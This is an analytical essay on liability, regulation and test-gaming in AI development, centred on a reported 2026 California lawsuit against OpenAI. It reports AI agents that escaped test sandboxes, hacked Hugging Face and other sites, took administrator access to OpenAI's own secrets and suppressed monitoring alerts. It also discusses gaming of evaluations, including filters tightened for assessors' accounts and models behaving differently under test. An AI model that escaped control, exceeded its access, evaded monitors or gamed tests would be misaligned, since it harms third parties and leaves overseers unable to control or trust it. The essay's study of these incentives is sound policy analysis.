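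| It monitored the models robustly and kept the tests under constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections during training and experiments that its public models have |

The allegation about missing protections may have an innocent explanation. A developer that wants to know how well a model can hack may have to test it without the filters that make it refuse, so removing them was deceptive only if OpenAI had implied that it would keep them. The allegation about monitoring looks more damaging, because a company that oversees its tests constantly shouldn't have to learn of an attack from the victim. But the court will need the exact words and date of each statement, and will have to decide what a reader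 would have understood. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress from METR and similar groups that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test. A company could truthfully call that monitoring even if its customers thought a person was watching.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that Hugging Face wasn't the only victim. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, RubyGems (a library of shared code) and a German site called DseWiki. Other agents took data from websites run by Australia's government, and in one case agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations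 that its agents got into their systems, and the state says some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. That gap could matter a lot to a claim that OpenAI misled the public, although the company may have thought the other incidents too minor to announce.

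Besides the penalties and the surrender of profits, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the violations, end the nuisance and give back money or property it acquired through unfair competition. In an earlier California nuisance case, a judge in 2014 ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion to remove lead paint from homes, because they or firms they had taken over had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. An appeal court narrowed the order, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million. Some of the advertisements were from the early twentieth century, so the people who wrote them can hardly have expected that judgment.

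OpenAI had reason to expect scrutiny from California attorney general Rob Bonta. He had helped clear its restructuring in 2025 with a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. The agreement didn't prevent the July attack. It may have prevented others, but nobody outside the company could easily tell.

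### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the company briefed Attorney General Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The two accounts could both be accurate, since a company can brief investigators several times and still withhold the most important documents.

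Pusateri mainly argues that the state has singled out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. That may persuade the public, but American courts have long been wary of this argument. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radio to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried one, but the court still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case concerned negligence, which isn't one of California's claims, but a judge could reason similarly about how to contain a dangerous model.

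On 12 November, four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving more than one developer, including a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property themselves, so the nonprofits' case could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

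No court has tested any of the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week but mentions no new filing.

The case could affect developers even without a verdict. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge might order better monitoring, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might give a fuller account of what happened. An engineer at another company might learn more from OpenAI's internal messages about the sandbox than from the size of any fine. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

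### Checks that developers can expect

Newer laws make developers answer for their safety work even if nothing goes wrong. The European rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to the most powerful models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is among them.

| Law | What the developer must do | When duties apply | Largest penalty |
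|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models at release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
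| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028. A scheduled audit could influence a developer more than a penalty that depends on somebody noticing a problem, because the developer knows the audit is coming. The developer will also want to know what the auditor will examine, and the experience of the factories in Gujarat gives everyone else a reason to ask who chooses and pays the auditor.

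The American and European penalties justify very different spending on precautions. With the figures from the earlier example, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 justifies spending 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $80,000, which wouldn't pay for much of a six-week delay. A developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion could face a European fine of up to $600 million, which justifies spending $48 million. Several violations or bad publicity would raise the American figure, but the SB 53 fine is probably too small to change a major release by itself.

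SB 53 may have more effect by making voluntary frameworks enforceable. A large developer has to write a framework and comply with it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The developer can still revise its framework, but it has to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. That should make it riskier to make silent revisions like those Zhu found.

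The incident rule in SB 53 is narrow, mostly covering events in which somebody dies or is injured, or in which a catastrophic risk materialises. A model's hack of a company that hurt nobody would still count if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue for months about whether the July attack meets that test, but OpenAI would have had 15 days to decide whether to report it.

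### A dispute over one sentence

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in breach of its own framework. It was the first public accusation under the law to attract wide attention. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework requires special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

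OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI thought the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and it didn't think this model could.

OpenAI may well have meant that all along. But if unclear wording protects a company, its lawyers have little reason to write more clearly in future. So a law that holds companies to their own promises can lead them to make weaker ones. Regulators could counter this by setting minimum requirements for each framework, or by interpreting any ambiguity against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance policies.

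Companies have made some changes shortly before a legal duty began. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each said they would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. The duties the code covers started on 2 August. On 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for it. The law requires companies to publish such frameworks and almost certainly prompted this one. However, Anthropic presented much of the content as things it was already doing, so the document is weak evidence that its engineers changed anything.

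### What liability does to precaution

The research on liability comes from older industries. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers that paid different amounts for liability insurance. At low and moderate levels, firms with higher liability costs spent more on research and development. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels, the effect reversed. The link was stronger for product design than for manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were designing safer products to avoid lawsuits. But the study measured research and new products, not accidents, and insurance costs were not randomly assigned to firms.

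Evidence from hospitals bears more directly on safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five American states that limited the damages patients could recover in malpractice suits. Preventable harm to patients then gradually increased compared with states that hadn't changed their rules. A gradual increase is plausible because a hospital that worries less about lawsuits won't dismiss its safety staff immediately, but might not replace them when they leave.

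Liability can also drive out companies that did nothing wrong. Galasso and Luo (2022) describe such a case in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*. In the 1980s, a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, which it bought from DuPont for a tiny fraction of the implant's price. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead because it still had money. DuPont won nearly all of the cases, but the trouble far outweighed the profit. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants, including those unrelated to jaws, then fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect the suppliers.

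AI developers also depend on suppliers for whom they may be minor customers. Suppose a small company sells sealed test environments for $200,000 a year, and a model escapes from one and does $300 million of damage. The company's competitors may decide that selling these environments isn't worth the risk. Developers would then have to build their own, and some would build worse ones.

Users can also prevent accidents, and they may take more care if they can't sue. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft over a certain age. They found that those planes became less likely to crash, apparently because pilots and owners were more careful. A hospital that gives an AI agent access to its records can similarly decide how much access to allow. Hugging Face couldn't make that decision in those tests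 because it wasn't OpenAI's customer. The case for making the developer pay for harm is strongest when the victim never agreed to take part.

Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect that moderate liability would lead AI developers to take more precautions. They provide very little evidence about how many more, or about how much liability would lead a developer to stop offering a product instead of making it safer.

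### When honest words become evidence

A developer that expects a lawsuit could also try to leave less evidence, and Bonta's complaint gives it some reason to. To argue that the attack was foreseeable, he cites OpenAI's warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI cyberattacks. Associated Press reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report from the next month saying that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those two publications gave outsiders useful information about the danger, but they are now part of the case against the company.

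In a similar example, Florida's attorney general alleges in the state's lawsuit that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the complaint also cites a later admission by OpenAI's own preparedness team that the testing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". A member of another team who reads that might decide to make her next criticism in person rather than in writing.

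Google is the clearest case of a technology company reducing its records because it expected lawsuits and investigations. In 2008, it changed its internal chat system to delete most messages after a day unless someone chose to keep them. It also trained employees to avoid words that might look bad in an antitrust case. Despite the missing chats, Judge Amit Mehta found enough evidence to rule in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He was taken aback by how far the company had gone to "avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants", but he didn't punish it for the missing chats.

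Research is mixed on whether shareholder lawsuits lead companies to disclose more or less. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied 827 American lawsuits over what companies had told investors, and found that the companies disclosed less afterwards. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied three legal events that changed how easily shareholders could sue, and found that companies published more earnings forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit rose and fewer when it fell.

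These results could both be right. Companies that have just been through a lawsuit over something they said may become cautious about saying anything, while companies that fear a lawsuit over silence may prefer to announce bad news early. Much then depends on what the law punishes. An AI company can safely stay silent if it can be liable only for false statements, but not if it also has to report incidents within 72 hours.

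OpenAI's behaviour after July doesn't fully fit either view. On 16 September, while Bonta was investigating, it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. It also published technical reports and let outsiders publish theirs. But if the state is right, OpenAI was withholding the details of dozens of incidents from investigators at about the same time.

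Hospitals have argued for decades about whether admitting mistakes invites lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. But admitting mistakes didn't produce the surge in lawsuits that many lawyers feared.

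Organisations can also learn about themselves from lawsuits. *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (Schwartz, 2013) surveyed more than 400 hospital staff who worked on risk and quality, and found that many hospitals used claims and the evidence from lawsuits to identify problems that their own reporting systems had missed. AI developers probably can't rely on victims to fill the gaps in their records, because the owner of a website may not know that an AI agent visited, whereas most injured patients at least know that they are ill.

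### Writing the memo anyway

Whether an honest memo hurts a company depends on what the company does with it. Suppose an engineer notices that the company's monitor misses some attacks, and the chance of a serious incident is 4%. An incident would cost the company $500 million in court, or $700 million if the other side finds a memo proving that the company knew about the problem.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company faces a 4% chance of a $500 million loss if an engineer doesn't write a memo about a risk. The expected loss is $20 million. The memo would raise the possible loss to $700 million, but if the company used it to halve the risk, the expected loss would fall to $14 million. Writing the memo would therefore save money as long as the repair cost less than $6 million. If nobody acted on the memo, the expected loss would rise to $28 million, so a company that doesn't intend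 to fix its problems has a reason to keep its engineers quiet. The repair might also cost far more than $6 million, in which case even a fairly responsible company could be tempted to do the same.

Deleting records becomes riskier once a company can foresee a lawsuit. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. In Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, which Epic won, the judge told jurors they could assume that chats Google had deleted would have hurt its case. This risk deters people from destroying messages, but they can still avoid putting things in writing.

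In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair that a company made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault before it. OpenAI can therefore strengthen its test environments without the repair being used as proof of earlier fault. The rule doesn't protect a candid report on why the old environments failed, although other developers could learn more from that report than from the repair.

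Aviation protects reports more directly. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation some other way. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Pilots trust NASA partly because it can't punish them. An equivalent for AI would also need a body without the power to punish, because few engineers will report mistakes to an office that is suing their employer.

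A 2005 federal law lets American hospitals analyse their errors with outside experts and keeps the analysis out of most court cases, while the patient's original medical records stay available. A similar law for AI developers could protect a team's discussion of what went wrong but leave the monitoring logs open to a court. It would also have to require companies to keep those logs, because otherwise a company could record anything embarrassing only in the protected analysis.

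Legal protection doesn't always produce the expected benefit. Many American states passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, hoping that apologies would prevent lawsuits. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) found in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* that the laws didn't reduce lawsuits, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. Perhaps some patients learned from the apology that there had been a mistake, which was good for them even if it was unwelcome to their doctors.

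SB 53 has narrower protections. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist can't simply request them, but the attorney general can still act on them. It also bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for such reports. An engineer who knows that the monitor was off for a week in June can use that channel even if her manager doesn't want a written record.

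## When developers build to pass the test

A developer that expects an inspection or a lawsuit has a reason to improve whatever the inspector or court will examine. This can make the whole system less safe, because it leaves the team less time to work on other safeguards.

### Paying for one task out of several

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers concentrate on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

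Suppose the worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance, and divides their effort between an unmeasured task (*t*₁) and a measured one (*t*₂). The worker's expected gain is

fixed wage + α × (measured performance from *t*₂) − cost of (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The burden on the worker depends only on total effort, so moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one raises their pay without adding to the burden. With any positive bonus, the worker will move every hour. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is therefore zero. The employer should pay a fixed wage and explain how to divide the time. This works in the model because people will do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it.

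Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can't easily measure a builder's attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would reduce it. Commercial contracts often do reward finishing on time, probably because commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality.

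The conclusion is less bleak if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, developers who improve their logs to help their monitor pass a test may also find other failures easier to investigate.

Suppose instead that the team has ten engineer-months to divide between two safeguards. The assessor will test the first, a monitor, but has no test for the second. Each month spent on the monitor removes 1 unit of expected harm, and each month spent on the other safeguard removes 2. (In practice the benefit per month would shrink as a safeguard improved, which is a reason to work on both.) If the team splits its time evenly, it removes 5 + 10 = 15 units. If it cares only about the test, it spends all ten months on the monitor and removes 10. The assessor sees the monitor's contribution double from 5 to 10, but total protection falls by a third.

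Without the test, a careless company might have spent only one month on each safeguard and removed 3 units. If the test makes it spend ten months on the monitor instead, it removes 10. The same test can therefore make a careful company's model more dangerous and a careless company's model safer. With these figures, the test does harm only if the company would otherwise have spent more than about 6.7 months on the two safeguards, divided evenly between them.

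### Four ways to raise a score

The team could respond to the assessor's test in any of these ways, or in several at once.

| Response | What the team does | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Builds a monitor that catches more attacks of all kinds | Better |
| Shifted effort | Moves engineers to the monitor from safeguards that nobody tests | Better or worse, depending on what they stop doing |
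| Selective reporting | Tests many versions of the monitor and reports the best score | Mostly unchanged |
| Deception | Makes the monitor stricter when it detects the assessor's test | Unchanged, or worse if people rely on the result |

All four raise the score, so an assessor who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Shifting effort doesn't require dishonesty. The engineers may believe the assessor chose to test the most important safeguard, and sometimes they will be right.

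### Higher marks on one exam

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began attaching serious consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff could lose their jobs if the school didn't improve. Pupils in three grades had to reach a minimum score in reading and maths to move up a year.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared the results with what earlier trends and the pupils' backgrounds predicted. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than predicted, and reading scores about 0.2 higher. A gain of 0.3 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Scores in comparable Midwestern cities stayed roughly flat over the same period.

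Chicago's pupils also took a state exam that didn't count towards promotion or probation. Jacob found no comparable jump in those scores. After he adjusted for earlier trends, the new policy appeared to have lowered them slightly.

The maths questions provide part of the explanation. By 1998, the share of correct answers had risen by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points on questions that required estimation, interpreting data or solving problems. The Iowa test contained more plain arithmetic than the state exam, so teachers had good reason to have pupils practise it. In reading, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but nearly twice as much on the last fifth of the exam as on the first fifth, probably because they were trying harder to finish.

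Teachers also seem to have shifted their attention towards maths and reading. Gains in those subjects were two to four times as large as gains in science and social studies, which had no consequences attached. Schools also changed who took the exam. The proportion of pupils in special education, many of whose scores didn't count, rose by between 14% and 24% in the tested grades. If the rules required tests only for new models, an AI developer could similarly avoid them by calling its next model an update.

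It isn't clear that the pupils lost anything. Science and social studies scores still rose, and so did the state exam scores in absolute terms. Arithmetic is also worth learning. But a parent who took the Iowa results as evidence of a general improvement in mathematics would have been too optimistic.

### The best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

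*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which published a score only for the version each company chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March.

Submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best rating can inflate that rating even if the versions are identical, because votes depend partly on luck. Suppose luck shifts ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that submits one version will get the right rating on average, but the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

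Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes much of the paper. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead would win about 52% of contests. LMArena also objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in a simulation where testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about this simulation, since elsewhere it gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions.

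LMArena is right that the two scores for the identical model are within the margin of error, but a company that submits many versions exploits that error. The error shrinks as votes accumulate, so it matters how many new votes a model has received when people first read its rating. LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. It has also publicly logged changes to its methods since September 2025.

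The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replies that its policy, published in March 2024, lets anyone do so if the site has room. It adds that it helped Cohere, an AI company that employs several of the researchers, test nine unreleased models. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so the researchers have an interest in the outcome, as LMArena does.

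In an earlier reply, which Willison quotes on his blog, the operators stressed that they published only the score of the model a company released. This stops a company from advertising the score of a model nobody can use, but the company can still use private scores to decide which model to release. According to The Decoder, the operators think that is good if it helps companies find the version people prefer.

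Some of the versions really will be better than others, but visitors to the site may prefer a chattier model that is no better at other work. When Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because they hadn't found it that good. A possible reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a version optimised for conversation, slightly different from the one users could get.

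Companies can also train a model on the kind of questions that a benchmark contains. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result doesn't establish an equal gain on the leaderboard itself. The experiment also doesn't prove that any company trained its models this way, but it does show that, much as in Chicago, a large gain on a benchmark can come with little general improvement.

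### Volkswagen's emissions software

American regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers at a set pattern of speeds. Nobody turns the steering wheel, so it isn't hard to write software that detects the test. Volkswagen's engineers began writing such software before stricter American limits took effect in 2007, according to Automotive Fleet's account of the Justice Department's case. The diesel cars met the limits during tests, but on the road they emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at times more than 40 times the American standard.

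Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to offences that included misleading regulators and obstructing justice by destroying documents. It also agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together, the payments come to roughly $7,300 per car.

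The software kept *q*, the chance that a judge who looks finds the lapse, close to zero, so regulators could have repeated the laboratory test every week and still found nothing. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on ordinary roads and found that two Volkswagen diesels emitted many times the legal limit. After the results came out in 2014, the company denied cheating for more than a year.

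An AI company could copy this method by making its filters stricter for accounts it knows belong to an assessor. AI models may also behave differently when tested without anyone intending it.

### Making a test harder to game

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests rewarding the score less. If a poor result delayed a release by a week instead of cancelling it, the team would have less reason to abandon its other safeguards. Lower stakes would also ease the kind of pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. But a careless company that acted only because of the threat may go back to two months' work.

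A company can also give tested and untested work to separate teams. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The AI company could reserve five of its ten engineer-months for a separate team that works on the untested safeguard. This helps only if executives don't take those engineer-months back when the monitor is about to fail its test.

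#### Hidden and changing tests

Developers find it harder to prepare narrowly for a test when they don't know the questions. Suppose the assessor finds a way to test the other safeguard too, then secretly picks one of the two and credits the team only for the harm that safeguard removes. A month of work on the other safeguard removes twice as much harm as a month on the first, so the team will prefer to work on it if the chance that she picks it is more than one in three.

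Chicago's schools provide good evidence that a fresh test can expose false results. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year, for instance by filling in pupils' answers. In 2002 the district retested 117 classrooms using a different version of the exam, which its own staff guarded closely. Jacob and Levitt helped choose the classrooms, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Some had both large score gains and suspicious answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many pupils.

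In reading, the most suspicious classrooms lost 16.2 points on the retest, slightly more than a typical pupil gains in a year. A randomly chosen group lost only 2.3 points across reading and maths, so the big losses can't just be due to pupils trying less hard the second time. Classrooms with large gains but no suspicious answers kept those gains, so the retest identified good teachers as well as those who had cheated.

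But the district could afford to retest no more than 120 classrooms, including those it used for comparison, although Jacob and Levitt thought teachers were cheating in about 200. A few principals and parents refused to take part. Changing the questions also makes results harder to compare. Chicago rotated versions of its exam, and some teachers thought the 1997 reading test was harder than earlier ones. If so, it may have hidden some of that year's improvement.

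Hidden tests are especially hard to keep secret in AI. If an assessor sends her questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Singh and colleagues note that companies that connect their models to Chatbot Arena this way can collect every question visitors ask those models. An assessor can avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but then the developer has to trust her with the model's weights. Hiding the questions also prevents the developer from pointing out faulty ones.

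#### Random timing

Surprise inspections make it harder to prepare for one particular week, but they work only if the inspector can see something that matters on the day. If the team switches its monitor off one week in ten, one random visit has a 10% chance of catching it. Three visits have a 27% chance, and the assessor would need 22 to reach 90%. Each visit interrupts the engineers and takes the assessor a day. Surprise laboratory tests wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, because its software detected the test itself.

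#### Monitoring in use

The road tests worked because the cars were in ordinary use. An assessor could similarly examine a sample of what an AI model does for real customers, including how often the monitor missed something. She would see problems that nobody had thought to test for. She might also see patients' records or a company's secrets, so someone would have to remove private details or get customers' consent, and either step would make the sample incomplete.

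Real conditions also vary, which makes it harder to set a fair limit. When the European Union introduced road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. Monitoring products in use finds faults only after customers have them, so it can't replace a test before release.

#### Asking how the team got its score

An assessor can ask how the team spent its ten engineer-months, even if she can't test everything it built. If all ten went on the monitor, she will know the other safeguard got nothing. She can also ask how many versions the team tested and see all their scores. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once. They suggest a maximum of three.

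Looking at the process might also have exposed Volkswagen earlier. According to the Justice Department's account in Automotive Fleet, people at an internal meeting had disagreed about the project's direction. An outsider with the right to interview engineers might have learned of the disagreement if any of them had felt safe enough to talk.

This takes much longer than reading a score, and it needs an assessor who understands the work. The company may also start to manage its records as carefully as its scores, for example by listing an engineer under the untested safeguard when she spends her days on the monitor. Persuasive explanations weren't a sign of accuracy in the forecasting tournament, so the assessor should still run the test.

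#### Rewarding companies that report failures

A regulator can offer a lower penalty for failures that a company reports itself. Suppose a company discovers a flaw that would cost it $500 million if someone else found it, and the chance of that is one in ten. Staying quiet has an expected cost of $50 million, so reporting the flaw saves money only if the penalty is less than that, a discount of more than 90%.

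Even with the discount, a penalty just under $50 million deters the company about as much as the gamble did, and the regulator learns about the flaw. But the victims may find the discount hard to accept, and private lawsuits could still cost the company more than the discount saves it. A company could also avoid the penalty by never looking for flaws, so the regulator would have to require a search. And if companies earned credit for every failure they reported, some would send in hundreds of trivial ones, which the regulator's staff would have to read to find the few that mattered.

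## Which engineering and release decisions changed

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled the release of a model it had planned to launch within weeks. Both companies knew that regulators, evaluators and journalists would examine what they did. But both had also just learned that their models had broken into other people's computers, which is sufficient reason to stop even without outside scrutiny.

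Four questions help tell these explanations apart. Before making the decision, did the company expect somebody to judge it? Did the decision depart from the commercial plan? Did anyone record the reason for it? And could an incident, a technical fault or a rival's move explain it equally well?

By 2026 AI companies expected to be judged on nearly everything they did, so that expectation alone doesn't help much to explain a particular decision. In May OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, so it was expecting legal scrutiny well before that summer. A company's stated reason is more useful if the company wrote it down before the decision, because afterwards it may already be preparing its defence.

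| Decision | Expected judge | Departure from plan | Stated reason | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report (March 2025) | Public, governments | None | Release was experimental | Competition |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card (April 2025) | Public, governments | None | Not a frontier model | Competition |
| OpenAI keeps graders from reading a model's reasoning | Anyone who monitors the model later | Gives up a way to correct the model | Keeps the reasoning useful for monitoring | OpenAI's own need for monitors that work |
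| Anthropic freezes its training environments (April 2026) | None in particular | About a month | Published in August | Faults in training |
| OpenAI pauses training and delays Astra (summer 2026) | Regulators, White House, public | Some weeks | Rule from 2025, posts in August | July attack |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training (summer 2026) | Regulators, evaluators, public | Several weeks of some training | Published on 31 August | Its own incidents |
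| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber features (September 2026) | Regulators, public | Fewer customers get them | Critical rating | Fear of misuse, earlier practice |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September 2026) | Regulators, evaluators, public | 11 days | Published within days | Another escape |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Regulators, customers, public | Cancels an October launch | Poor results in internal tests | Faulty product |
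| OpenAI proposes safety cases (September 2026) | Executives, board, auditors | Slower releases, by its account | Published guidelines | Earlier escapes |

Mark Zuckerberg also said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. To assess that claim, an outsider would need the original launch date, the test results behind the delay and a list of what Meta changed before releasing the model.

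### OpenAI's summer pause

Immediately after the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes these decisions to the attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability.

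Before the attack, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not the company planned to release them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. Altman later said the pause was in line with OpenAI's commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

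OpenAI wrote the rule sixteen months before having to follow it, and Astra had played no part in the attack. This is better evidence that the rule influenced the decision than an explanation written afterwards would be. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm, so it might have slowed down any powerful model even without the rule.

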